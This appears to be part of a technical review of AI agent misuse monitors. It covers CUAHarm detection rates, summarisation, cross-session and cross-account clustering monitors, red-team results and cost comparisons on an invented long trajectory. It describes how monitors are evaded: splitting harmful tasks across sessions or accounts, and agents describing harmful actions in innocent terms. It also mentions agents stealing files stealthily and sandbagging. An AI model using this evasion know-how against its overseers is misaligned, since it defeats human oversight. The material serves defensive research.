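In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried hierarchical summarisation outside Anthropic. Their benchmark, CUAHarm, has 52 malicious computer-use tasks, such as turning off a firewall, stealing stored keys or deleting system logs. Agents worked in a sandbox and had at most 15 steps per task. The researchers measured the share of these tasks that a monitor identified as malicious.

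The ordinary monitors judged the agent's work at every step, and one flag at any step was enough. One version also read the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning, while the other saw only the actions. These are the detection rates for agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Step-by-step monitor | With instruction and reasoning | Actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.5% | 69.4% |
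| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 72.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.7% | 69.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.0% | 63.9% |

The columns are not exactly comparable, because the second leaves out tasks that the agent refused before it took any action.

An earlier version of the paper reported that hierarchical summarisation raised detection by 3.9 percentage points, or two more tasks out of 52, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the monitor. That would bring the monitor to about 79 per cent, still below each of the other three models when they judged step by step. The current version reports an improvement of up to 13 per cent, with Claude 4 Sonnet gaining more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet when both monitored a Claude 4 Sonnet agent. This is five to seven more tasks out of 52, depending on whether the figure is relative or in percentage points. The method may therefore depend a good deal on the model that writes the summaries,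 although the difference between the two monitors is uncertain with so few tasks.

All of these scores come from malicious tasks, so they include no false positive rate. Tian and colleagues had written harmless counterparts of the 52 tasks to study why agents refuse, and running the monitors on those would have provided one.

The records were also short. One run through all 104 tasks in the benchmark typically used 0.5 to 1.5 million tokens, about 90 per cent of them on the 52 computer-use tasks. That is roughly 9,000 to 26,000 tokens per computer-use task, counting earlier output again each time the agent reread it. A model could easily have read any of these records whole. The harm also didn't depend on combining many interactions from one user. The experiment is reasonable evidence that summarising can help a monitor judge a short attack, but it provides little evidence about the two problems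 that Anthropic's design was meant to solve.

### Text that the agent wrote

A summariser must work out what the user wanted and what happened, and the agent's own account often contains a ready answer to both. The agent may be wrong without intending to deceive, as when it reports that a backup succeeded although the command failed. It may also describe a harmful action in harmless terms. If the summary repeats the agent's description, the second model treats it as fact and has no commands or results to check it against.

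Tian and colleagues found that access to an agent's reasoning can help a monitor detect harmful behaviour or lead it to miss that behaviour. In one example, an agent copied a user's pictures into an upload folder. The monitor classified this as ordinary file management when it had only the commands, but it detected the theft when it also had the agent's reasoning, which mentioned doing this stealthily. In another example, the agent overloaded a computer's processor and shut the machine down. A monitor with only the commands flagged this, but one that also had the reasoning classified it as a legitimate stress test.

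Reasoning helped in most of their comparisons. The main exception was Mistral Large 2, where all four monitors caught the agents somewhat more often without it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the monitor, detection was 66.7 per cent from the actions alone and 57.7 per cent when the monitor also saw the instruction and reasoning. Wijk and colleagues saw a similar effect in the Hugging Face investigation, where an analysis agent tended to side with the agent whose transcript it was reading.

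Anthropic keeps its summariser's exact instructions secret to make it harder to attack. This should hinder an outsider trying to tailor text to the wording of the prompt. It protects less against a plausible but false account of the work, which can mislead a reader whatever the instructions are.

An operator can tell the summariser to take outcomes from the tools' results and to mark any claim that rests only on the agent's word. The operator could also produce two summaries, one from the full text and one from the commands and results alone, and send the interaction to a reviewer when the summaries conflict. Producing two summaries would double the reading, and tool results can include text the agent wrote earlier, such as a file it saved and later reopened.

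## Evidence that no single transcript contains: monitoring across sessions and accounts

A better summary or a closer reading can recover evidence only if it is in the record, and Xu studied cases where the evidence is missing. In the delivery-address example, the transcript reads the same whether the address belongs to the customer or to someone else.

If a monitor flags 30 per cent of such transcripts, it will flag about 30 per cent of the leaks and 30 per cent of the proper answers, because it has no information that distinguishes them. A more capable monitor could flag more or fewer, but its recall would still equal its false positive rate. Xu scores monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that the monitor passes. Here that is (30 + 70)/2, or 50 per cent, the same as random guessing.

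The general rule for any monitor that reads one transcript is:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

P₀ gives the probability of each possible transcript when the conduct is proper, and P₁ gives it when the conduct is wrong. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no transcript in common. If 40 per cent of leaks contained something that never appears in a proper answer, and the rest looked exactly like proper answers, TV would be 0.4 and the ceiling would be 70 per cent, whatever the size of the model.

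### Absent evidence and overlooked evidence

To test monitors at a TV of exactly 0, Xu wrote 40 kinds of request for personal data, each with four interchangeable answers, then chose at random which answer belonged to the customer and which to somebody else. Nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4, scored close to 50 per cent, which is the best any monitor can do at that TV.

Xu then made the leaks obvious. For example, the service might answer a request for a delivery address with a blood group. A 20-line program that checked whether the value was the right kind scored 100 per cent, but the nine models averaged 60.9 per cent and the best scored 70 per cent. More capable models did not do noticeably better, although a comparison of only nine models would detect only a large difference.

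Adding one sentence that told the monitor to check whether the value suited the field raised the average score of seven models on the blood-group transcripts from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent. Those transcripts contained the evidence, but the models had overlooked it. The same sentence left the models at chance on the transcripts with a TV of 0, because the evidence was absent, and no change to the prompt, the model or the reading order helps in that case. The dangerous commands that Martin and Roger's monitors missed in long coding transcripts were present but overlooked, so reminders and frequent checks could help there.

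Xu let the monitors answer that they could not verify a case, but they gave that answer in only 12.6 per cent of the cases that nobody could have verified. Llama-3.1-8B instead approved 98 per cent of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81 per cent of the proper answers.

### Comparing two runs

An operator can supply the missing evidence by rerunning the request with the other customer's data changed. Xu measured how much the second run helped, with and without an explicit rule for comparing the values:

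| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Transcripts of two runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true value | 68.2% | 100.0% |

Under the rule, a monitor with only one transcript had to imagine the second run. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2 per cent of the time, far less often than a random guess among four values would, because the models usually repeated the value they had just read. The last row covers only six models, fewer than the other rows, so small differences between rows mean little.

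Xu also placed the exchange in the middle of agent sessions with tool calls and results, and varied the sessions' length from 2 to 64 turns. With one transcript, average accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent at every length, because a single transcript did not contain the evidence.

When given two runs and the rule, some models did perform worse on longer sessions. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model and Qwen-2.5-72B had the losses of up to 39 points mentioned earlier, and were barely better than chance at 64 turns. The other five stayed level or gained up to 9 points. The average across all seven declines smoothly, but no individual model followed that pattern, and results on short sessions did not show which two would fail. A monitor can therefore still overlook the evidence after being given the missing transcript.

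The sessions were synthetic and the models are now old, so operators' results may not match the 39 points, but the figure is a reason for them to test their own monitors at several lengths. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which two AI judges had approved, the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Fixing this overturned three of Xu's findings.

Reruns are also less practical than they look in the table, because somebody has to decide what to compare. When the monitors compared only the value the customer had asked for, they caught 99.7 per cent of leaks in that value but only 1.4 per cent of leaks in details mentioned in passing. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4 per cent of the leaks in passing details but also blocked 75.7 per cent of clean traffic, because a model words its answers differently each time.

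### Many sessions from one account

Misuse spread over several sessions is usually easier to detect than this, because the missing evidence already exists in other transcripts, so nobody has to rerun anything. In the billing job, the company needs to combine Monday's and Thursday's transcripts.

A monitor could join all the sessions into one long input. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this with Claude models as the reader. On cases rewritten to make the harm much harder to see within one session, the reader of the joined log lost about half of the recall it had on an easier set, and so did a reader that judged each session separately. The joined log fitted comfortably in the context window. The only reader whose recall held up was given the 50 highest-ranked fragments from all the sessions. Each set has just 54 scenarios and the prompts were first drafts, so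 the results are better evidence of which designs deserve further work than of how much recall each would achieve.

Xu cites similar evidence from coding agents that spread an attack over several code changes, a problem like the one with the settings file. Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland found that monitors were still easy to evade when they only read more of the accumulated history. When they added a monitor that tracked suspicious links between changes, the share of gradual attacks that escaped fell from 93 to 47 per cent.

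Summaries of one user's activity, as in Anthropic's monitor for computer use, are another way to bring sessions together. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, keep an inventory instead. Experts list the components that each kind of attack needs. After every session, a model reads the agent's output and marks which components the user has obtained, with a 1 for present and a 0 for absent. Software combines the sessions so that a 1 stays a 1:

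Session 1: 1 0 0 0
Session 2: 0 0 0 0
Session 3: 0 0 1 0
Inventory: 1 0 1 0

The system flags the user when the inventory contains a chosen fraction of any attack's components. Harmless sessions can't dilute the earlier evidence, because they leave the inventory unchanged. The inventory records what the agent produced, not the user's stated purpose, which is easy to invent.

In a test of 336 scenarios, the inventory had a recall of 75.0 per cent, compared with 72.0 per cent for a store of each user's 20 most suspicious messages and 44.6 per cent for judging sessions one at a time. These rates are consistent with 168 attacks, of which the three methods caught 126, 121 and 75. Keeping evidence across sessions clearly helps, but catching five more attacks is little reason to prefer the inventory to the store. The published precision figures imply six false alarms for the inventory and three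 for judging sessions separately, so the higher recall probably comes with more false alarms.

The scenarios covered only two kinds of harm, and the inventory can't detect an attack whose components nobody has listed. Isak and Dressman also mention a simpler option for harm that accumulates in a company's own code, as in the billing job. The company has all the changes, so a reviewer can read them together. Even then, AI reviewers in a benchmark they cite approved roughly one in four of the resulting insecure changes.

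### Grouping requests by content

Both the inventory and the 20-message store depend on knowing which sessions belong to the same user. An earlier design in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) did too, since it kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts from a history of up to 400. But harmful work can also be divided among accounts. In one set of tests, a standard monitor that read one conversation at a time caught such work a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack.

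A stateful monitor from May 2026, built to detect misuse of agents for cyberattacks, groups requests by their content and not by who sent them. It handles each request in five steps:

1. A local monitor reads the request in its own conversation and gives it a suspicion score.
2. An embedding model converts the request into a list of numbers. Requests with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Software compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster of earlier requests and assigns the request to the nearest, or to a small set of related clusters.
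4. The cluster stores its most suspicious entries, each with a score, a session identifier and a shortened extract of the text. Software removes duplicates.
5. If the request or its cluster has accumulated enough suspicion, a language model reads a summary of the cluster together with the stored entries and decides whether to allow the request.

In a hypothetical case, five requests from five accounts each score 0.3, so none of them triggers a monitor of single conversations that raises an alarm at 0.8. If the system puts all five in one cluster and calls the language model when a cluster's scores total 1.5, the fifth request prompts a review of all five. The principle is the same as for accumulating weak evidence within one session, but the monitor also has to work out which pieces belong together.

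The language model's instructions tell it to give much more weight to a pattern that recurs across sessions than to repetition within one. They also tell it to treat the stored extracts as untrusted and ignore any commands in them, since an attacker may have written the text.

### The cost per request

For every request, the monitor computes a local score and an embedding, then compares the embedding with the clusters. With 10,000 clusters and embeddings of 1,000 numbers each, the comparison takes about 10 million multiplications, a thousandth of what a language model with 10 billion parameters needs for a single token. Comparing every cluster with every other would take about 50 billion. The monitor avoids this by never regrouping everything when a new request arrives. Its measured computation rose in proportion to the number of clusters, as expected from this design, and so did the space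 needed for stored entries.

The language model in step 5 requires the most computation, but most traffic never reaches it. The added delay was negligible for about 99 per cent of user traffic. A user in the remaining 1 per cent may have to wait while the model reads extracts from other people's sessions.

Unlike in the cascades described earlier, a request with a low score can still reach the language model because of the other requests in its cluster. This doesn't help a request in the wrong cluster.

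### Recall and false alarms in simulated traffic

The researchers tested the monitor on simulated datacentre traffic, with 10 or 100 times as much harmless activity as harmful. A campaign is one complete attempt at misuse, however many conversations it involves, so recall here means the share of campaigns the monitor caught.

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
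|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Stateful | up to 87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times, more sensitive | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times, more sensitive | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The last two rows show that, to catch 85 per cent of campaigns, the standard monitor had to flag more than twice as many harmless conversations.

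The stateful monitor also detected misuse about 30 per cent sooner. At the setting with 85.0 per cent recall, its time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3 per cent of campaigns. This let it flag misuse before the most harmful stages. However, a harmful step before detection could still do lasting damage, so a company could not rely on this monitor alone to prevent a theft of passwords.

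The advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, probably because each cluster fills up with harmless requests on the same subject, and some score high enough that they may be stored instead of the real evidence. The table doesn't show how quickly the advantage narrows, because the leads of about 12 points with 10 times as much harmless traffic and 11 points with 100 times were measured at different false positive rates.

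Real traffic may contain many more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. If a service has a million harmless conversations a month, the monitor would flag 14,700 of them at the stricter setting and 43,000 at the more sensitive one. That many false flags is manageable if each leads to another automated check, but would be hard to defend if each blocked somebody's work.

### Related activity inside and outside a conversation

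Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, making more than 100,000 attempts from 1,159 user IDs. They could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which a real attacker normally could not.

They exposed two weaknesses. Related requests sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and ambiguous entries stayed in the store too long and caused false alarms. The researchers responded by letting a request draw on several related clusters, removing duplicate entries and ranking the rest by how suspicious they were.

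In the exercise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), although nobody had designed it to do so. People who try to jailbreak a model tend to reuse variants of the same text, even when they switch accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when more related activity had accumulated in other sessions.

Activity within the same conversation did not have this effect. The flagging rate rose as the conversation grew from under 2,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 8,000, then stopped rising. The instruction to treat repetition within one session as weaker evidence may be part of the reason, and the shortened extracts also leave out most of a long conversation. In the slower theft in the billing job, the agent takes all three steps in one session, so this monitor would probably add little to one that reads the transcript itself.

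The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which the attackers divided a task within one conversation. With so few sessions, its true detection rate could be as low as about 90 per cent, and an operator can't infer from this result how it would perform on a conversation of 600,000 tokens. The researchers accept that someone who works hard enough to disguise a task can still complete part of it undetected.

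### People linked by mistake

Forty students working through the same security exercise would make similar requests about breaking into a practice machine. Those requests could easily form one cluster, and the monitor treats a pattern that recurs across many sessions as strong evidence of organised misuse.

The monitor's instructions are meant to prevent this mistake. Under them, a mention of vulnerabilities, security competitions or rewards for reporting bugs is not enough to block a request, and educational and defensive work should pass if it forms no coherent attack. They also include the caveat that the policy is deliberately cautious, can block legitimate defensive work and can do harm through false alarms. The language model must still judge whether a practice attack on a practice machine forms a "coherent attack", and the extracts it works from may omit the sentence in which a student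 mentions the course.

A false alarm of this kind is also harder for a user to contest than one triggered by her own transcript, where she can explain what she was doing. If the evidence is mostly other people's conversations, the provider can't show it to her without violating their privacy.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses no information about users, and discusses the same risk of treating harmless users with a common interest as coordinated attackers. To address this risk, the monitor embeds each request twice. One embedding model is trained to place fragments of the same harmful task close together, even if the fragments are about different subjects. A second model, left untrained on this task, acts as a check on requests that are merely about similar things. The system detected more than 76 per cent of harmful tasks it had not seen in training,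 and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2 per cent of harmless requests. That false positive rate is much lower than those in the table, but it is measured per request, not per conversation. If errors were independent, a harmless user who sent 50 requests would have up to a 10 per cent chance of at least one false flag.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different group with the same lead researcher, are less optimistic in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They point out that if the monitor splits a real group, it misses the harm, and if it merges strangers, their innocent requests can look harmful together. They tested ten policies, including an adaptation of the clustering design, and allowed each to block at most 1 per cent of harmless requests resembling the harmful ones and 0.5 per cent of unrelated requests. All ten either failed to stop the misuse or blocked too many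 harmless requests.

Their explanation extends Xu's argument from one transcript to a provider's entire traffic. Three people might each make an innocuous request. They may be strangers, or they may later combine the answers on a computer the provider never sees. If the requests are the same in both cases, the provider's records are too, and the provider can't tell which happened by analyzing them. This is another case of absent evidence, and the provider would need information from elsewhere, such as reliable proof of who its users are.

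Stronger identity checks would provide some of this evidence, but they would also shut out people who lack suitable documents or have good reasons not to show them. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or internet address. Each method can also link different people who share a card, a laptop or an office network.

### Records of people who did nothing wrong

A monitor that connects sessions has to keep information about conversations before anyone knows whether they matter, and nearly all of that information will concern innocent people. In the earlier example with 10,000 transcripts a month, 10 of them harmful, a monitor that kept 90 per cent of the harmful transcripts and 5 per cent of the harmless ones would store 9 harmful transcripts and about 500 harmless ones.

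How long the provider keeps these records limits what the monitor can find. If records are deleted after 30 days, the monitor could connect Monday's feature with Thursday's change of address, but not with a change made six weeks later. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of six chatbot developers' privacy policies, found that Google kept chats for 18 months by default and those seen by human reviewers for three years. Anthropic kept chats for five years, or for 30 days if users had declined to let the company train on them. All six developers appeared to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Long retention for safety purposes was therefore already common in consumer chatbots, although companies that run agents for their own work may have different rules.

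Some precautions reduce the exposure. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes a detector for psychological risks in chatbot conversations, recommends encrypting results, restricting access to them and deleting them once they are no longer needed. It also recommends testing the detector on synthetic conversations and outside datasets, so that staff need not routinely read what users wrote. These measures would suit a cross-account monitor as well. The paper also recommends that nobody use a flag to judge a particular user, which would not suit a cross-account monitor because its operator uses it to decide whose requests to block. The operator could still follow this recommendation in part by using a cluster's flag to start an investigation, and acting against an account only on evidence from that account.

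An inventory of ones and zeros reveals less than stored text, but it gives a reviewer nothing to check, and the published version never deletes entries. Suppose an attack has four components, and each harmless session has a 0.5 per cent chance of adding each component, independently of the others. An honest user has about a 0.2 per cent chance of having all four after 50 sessions, and a 71 per cent chance after 500. Deleting old entries would protect the user's privacy and make a false flag on the account less likely, but it would also let someone who spread an attack over a longer period escape detection.

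## One long trajectory read by each design: costs and misses compared

Nobody seems to have run all these designs on the same long record, so this section uses an invented one to compare their costs and misses roughly. A small company asks an agent to set up an online shop and tells it to spend no more than $1,000 in total. The agent takes 600 actions of 1,000 tokens each. At actions 50, 150, 250, 350, 450 and 550, it pays $190 for something the shop could plausibly use. The sixth payment takes the total from $950 to $1,140. At action 300, the agent uploads the customer list to an unfamiliar address.

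A monitor could recognise the upload from that one command. To detect the overspending, it needs the spending limit and has to add up payments that are 100,000 tokens apart.

### Tokens read by each design

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a general formula for what a monitor costs:

cost = p_in × Σₜ vₜ + p_out × s × Σₜ oₜ

Here vₜ is the number of tokens the monitor reads at check t, and oₜ is the number it writes. The prices per token are p_in and p_out, and s is the number of answers the monitor gives at each check if the operator averages several. With one answer per check and 2,000 tokens of instructions per call, the input for the shop record is:

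- Thirty chunks of 20 actions: 30 × (20,000 + 2,000) = 660,000 tokens.
- A sequential monitor that reads 20 new actions at a time with a 2,000-token running summary: 30 × (20,000 + 2,000 + 2,000) = 720,000 tokens.
- Two-level summarising, with 500 tokens for each of 30 pieces: 660,000 + 30 × 500 + 2,000 = 677,000 tokens.

Reading the full record once takes 600,000 tokens plus one set of instructions, so the design that reads the most tokens reads only about a fifth more than the one that reads the fewest. A ledger also adds few tokens. If one call reads the whole record and passes a 2,000-token ledger to a second call, the total is about 606,000 tokens.

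Input grows much faster when a monitor rereads the record from the start at each check. For a record of L tokens and n evenly spaced checks, it reads L(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. Checking after every 50 actions means 12 checks and 3.9 million tokens, while checking after every action means 600 checks and about 180 million tokens. Instructions would add 24,000 tokens in the first case and 1.2 million in the second.

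A probe adds almost no computation only if it is built into the agent's own processing. According to *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), a probe that runs separately has to process the current context again each time, which can take as much computation as the monitor that rereads most often.

### Prices and prompt caching

Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of 13 November 2026, lists its mid-priced model Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At that rate, reading the whole shop record once costs $1.20, and reading the 30 chunks costs $1.32. Rereading after every 50 actions costs $7.80, and rereading after every action costs about $361. Batch processing halves the price but delays the answer, so it suits a review of finished records but not a check during a run.

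Prompt caching would cut the cost of a monitor that checks after every action from $361 to about $19.50. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and reuses it for later requests that begin with the same text. On Sonnet 5.5, storing text costs $2.50 per million tokens if it expires after five minutes without use, or $4 if it expires after an hour. Reusing it costs $0.10 per million. At the five-minute rate, the monitor would store each of the 600,000 tokens once, for $1.50, and reuse about 179.7 million, for $17.97.

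The saving from caching depends on the time between checks. Anthropic's internal agents made about one decision every 80 seconds, and at that pace the shop job would take 13 hours. Checks after every 50 actions would then come 67 minutes apart, so even the one-hour cache would expire before each check. With caching on, the operator would pay $4 per million tokens to store text that no later request reused. The total would be $15.60, twice the price without caching. Checks after every ten actions would come 13 minutes apart and cost $4.17 with the one-hour cache, about half the price of checking every 50 actions without caching.

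More frequent checks also shorten the delay between a harmful action and the monitor reading it. If harm is equally likely at any action, the average delay is 24.5 actions with a check every 50 actions and 4.5 with a check every ten.

Costs differ under other providers' pricing rules. Morph's *OpenAI API Pricing (2026)* (2026) lists GPT-6.1 Sol at the same basic prices as Sonnet 5.5, with an option to store text for 12 hours at 2.5 times the input price. This would preserve the cache between checks 67 minutes apart, though OpenAI also charges a higher rate for long prompts. OpenAI's *API Pricing* listed reused text at a tenth of the input price for the older GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, compared with a twentieth for Sonnet 5.5.

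Surcharges for long prompts can make reading in chunks cheaper than one full reading. eesel AI's *OpenAI API pricing in 2026* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol costs $4 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 272,000 tokens, but $8 per million for every token in a longer prompt. One full reading of the shop record would therefore cost about $4.80, and 30 chunks would cost $2.64, even though the chunks contain more tokens in total. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's model for high-volume work, costs $0.10 per million tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and five times as much for longer ones. It could read all 30 chunks for less than 7 cents.

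### What each design would catch

A monitor that reads the whole trajectory in a single pass sees the upload with about 300,000 tokens on either side. Martin and Roger's monitors missed obvious commands most often in the middle of a long transcript, though extended thinking helped. The chunked monitor would read the upload as the last of only 20 actions. It would probably notice the upload, since Martin and Roger's monitors found such commands much more easily in short transcripts. Reading in chunks also caught much of the sandbagging that a full reading had missed in METR's records.

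No chunk contains more than one payment. Even if every chunk repeats the $1,000 limit, a $190 payment is well within it, so every chunk would score low. The chunked monitor would catch the overspending only if the agent wrote down what it was doing.

The sequential monitor could catch the overspending if its summary kept track of the payments. By action 550, the first payment must have been carried through 25 versions of the summary, the second through 20, and so on down to 5 for the fifth, which makes 75 chances of loss in total. If each payment had a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of being dropped from each version, independently of the others, all five would remain in only 0.98⁷⁵, or 22 per cent, of runs. Losing just one would bring the apparent total back down to $950. If the summary kept a single running total instead, only that number would have to be carried through, and it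 would remain in 60 per cent of runs. No experiment has measured this kind of loss in a monitor's own summaries.

Two-level summarising condenses each payment only once. With the same 2 per cent chance of losing each one, all six payments would reach the second level 89 per cent of the time. The upload is at greater risk, because the first model might describe it as "sent a file to a partner". In one version of the design, described in *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026), the first layer gives each raw segment a suspicion score as well as a summary, while later layers see only summaries. An operator could raise an alarm on a high first-layer score whatever the final verdict. That should make the system about as good as a chunked monitor at catching the upload, though this is an untested inference.

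A monitor that rereads the record after every action sees the upload at the end of one reading, where Martin and Roger's models could identify an obvious command. In the shop record, a monitor that checks every 50 actions also happens to check right after action 300. After action 550, both monitors can read all six payments, but the record is then 550,000 tokens long. Nobody has tested whether a model would add up the payments unprompted at that length.

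The payment ledger is designed to do this sum. Yang and colleagues' ledger helped with split payments in records of more than 50,000 tokens, but here the model that fills it in would have to find six payments in a record of more than 500,000. It would also miss the upload, because the ledger has no field for it. If all payments go through one tool, a short program could add up the amounts without a model and block the sixth payment before the money left, but somebody would first have to give the program the limit.

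In the table, an asterisk marks an inference that no experiment has checked. The other entries have some experimental support, but from shorter or different records. Costs cover only input to Sonnet 5.5 and assume no caching.

| Design | Input tokens | Input cost | Likely catches | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-transcript monitor | 600,000 | $1.20 | The upload, more often with extended thinking | The upload, if it answers without thinking; the overspending* |
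| Chunked monitor | 660,000 | $1.32 | The upload | The overspending* |
| Sequential monitor with running summary | 720,000 | $1.44 | The upload*; the overspending, if the summary keeps a total* | The overspending, if the summary loses a payment* |
| Two-level summaries | 677,000 | $1.35 | The overspending, if all six amounts survive* | The upload, if the summary makes it sound routine* |
| Payment ledger | 606,000 | $1.21 | The overspending, if the ledger is complete | The upload* |
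| Rereading every 50 actions | 3.9 million | $7.80 | The upload, if a check follows soon after | The overspending* |
| Rereading every action | 180 million | $361 | The upload, before action 301 | The overspending* |
| Probe on the agent's activations | Almost none | Almost none | The upload, if its training covered similar harm* | The overspending* |

### Alarms that come too early

An alarm can also come before the agent has done anything wrong. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. They gave a monitor credit only if its first alarm came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it executed the overall goal.

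In their tests on requests split into harmless-looking parts, a monitor that read only the current message caught 78 per cent of attacks at a false positive rate of up to 10 per cent. When the same model read everything so far and judged the agent's latest action, it caught 94 per cent. The difference roughly measures the benefit of the extra reading, at least on transcripts much shorter than the shop's. But even with the threshold that best suited this test, the first monitor raised its first alarm at the right time in only 33 per cent of attacks, and the second in 43 per cent. Nearly all the other alarms were early, often on preparatory steps. In the shop, an alarm at the second payment would interrupt an agent that still had $620 to spend.

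Accuracy also depends on what the monitor judges. A monitor that read everything so far had an AUROC of only 0.52 on harmful instructions hidden in tool results, barely better than chance, when it judged the intent behind the conversation's tasks. When it judged the agent's latest action from the same text, the AUROC rose to 0.985.

### Output, delay and human review

A 200-token verdict costs 0.2 cents on Sonnet 5.5, so verdicts on 30 chunks would add 6 cents in output costs. The first-level summaries would add 15 cents. The running summary adds 66 cents, nearly half the cost of its input, because the monitor rewrites the 2,000-token summary 30 times.

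Longer reasoning changes how the designs rank by cost. Pramod and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning can multiply a monitor's output by 10 to 100. If each verdict took 5,000 tokens, output would cost 5 cents for the single reading, $1.50 for the chunks and $30 for checks after every action. Output would then cost more than input for the chunks, and also for the frequent checks if their input is cached. Long reasoning is therefore much easier to afford in one reading than in 600.

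Delay depends on whether the calls can run at the same time. Suppose a model reads 10,000 tokens a second and writes 100. A full reading then takes about a minute. The calls for all 30 chunks of a finished record can run at once and take about four seconds, but the calls for the running summary must run in order, which takes 12 minutes. During a live run, rereading after every action without a cache would delay the agent by five hours in total. Caching would remove most of that wait, because the model would process only the newest 1,000 tokens in full each time.

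False alarms can cost more than reading the trajectory. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each alert, an alert costs $15. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless runs therefore adds an average of 15 cents per harmless run. If a monitor that reads in chunks wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, and the errors are independent, it flags 26 per cent of harmless runs. That adds an average of $3.90 per harmless run, nearly three times the cost of reading the chunks.

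OpenAI's internal monitor sent far fewer cases to people. AI News reports that it reviewed tens of millions of coding trajectories in about five months, and according to LLMBase, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts that needed human review. That is at most about one in 20,000. At $15 each, reviewing these alerts would add less than a tenth of a cent per trajectory. A low alert rate keeps review affordable, but it could also mean the monitor misses a lot.

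### A record of 3 million tokens

Now suppose the job takes 3,000 actions, with the same events five times as far apart. No single call to a model with a window of about a million tokens can hold the record. The designs that read each piece once still work, and their input grows roughly in proportion:

- 150 chunks: 3.3 million tokens, or $6.60.
- A running summary: 3.6 million tokens, or $7.20.
- Two-level summaries: about 3.38 million tokens, or $6.75.

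If a model could accept the whole record, rereading it after every action would take 4.5 billion tokens, 25 times as many as before. In practice, the monitor would have to drop or summarise early actions from around action 1,000.

A full-transcript monitor could read the transcript in four parts of 750,000 tokens each. Each part would still be long enough for the monitor to overlook an obvious command, and none would contain more than two of the six payments. The 150 chunks would remain short, but if errors were independent, a monitor with a 1 per cent false positive rate per chunk would flag 78 per cent of harmless runs.

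The extra length affects the running summary most. With a 2 per cent chance of loss each time the summary is rewritten, even the single running total would survive until the sixth payment only 8 per cent of the time. Two-level summarising would still pass on all six payments 89 per cent of the time, because it condenses each one as many times as before. However, the second model might overlook them in 75,000 tokens of summaries. No experiment has compared the two kinds of summary in this way.

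### The same work in ten sessions

If the original 600 actions fall into ten sessions of 60, a monitor that reads each session separately needs 10 × (60,000 + 2,000) = 620,000 tokens, or $1.24. The upload becomes easier to catch because it is the last action in the fifth session's fairly short transcript. But the payments fall in sessions 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so no session contains more than one. If the user stated the limit only in the first session, the later transcripts don't include it.

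Rereading all earlier sessions at the end of each new one would take 3.3 million tokens, or $6.60. Caching would not reduce this with one session a day, because Anthropic's one-hour cache and OpenAI's 12-hour cache would both expire between sessions. A stateful monitor could instead store 500 tokens of notes per session and read the notes with each new transcript. Over ten sessions, reading the notes adds 500 × (0 + 1 + ... + 9) = 22,500 tokens, which brings the total to 642,500 tokens and the price to about $1.29.

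For 5 cents more than separate readings, the monitor would have the information it needs to catch the overspending, if the notes include the limit and every payment. This is an inference, because no experiment has tested such notes on this task, though a selection of fragments worked better than the joined log in Azarafrooz's small test. The shop's monitor would probably also need an explicit rule to add up the payments and compare the total with the limit, just as the monitors that Xu gave a second transcript needed an explicit rule.

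### Combining designs

For the shop record, a chunked monitor and a payment total would complement each other. The calls that score the 30 chunks could also list the payments in each chunk, and a program could compare their sum with the user's limit. The input would stay at about 660,000 tokens. Together, they should catch both the upload and the overspending, but no published test seems to cover the combination.

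The benefit of combining two monitors depends on whether they miss the same cases. If one has a recall of 80 per cent and the other 60, and their misses are independent, together they catch:

1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.6) = 92 per cent

If the weaker monitor catches only cases that the stronger one also catches, the combined recall stays at 80 per cent. Two copies of one model with different instructions may be closer to this case than two designs that work from different evidence. False alarms also add up, to as much as 2 per cent of harmless runs if each monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of them.

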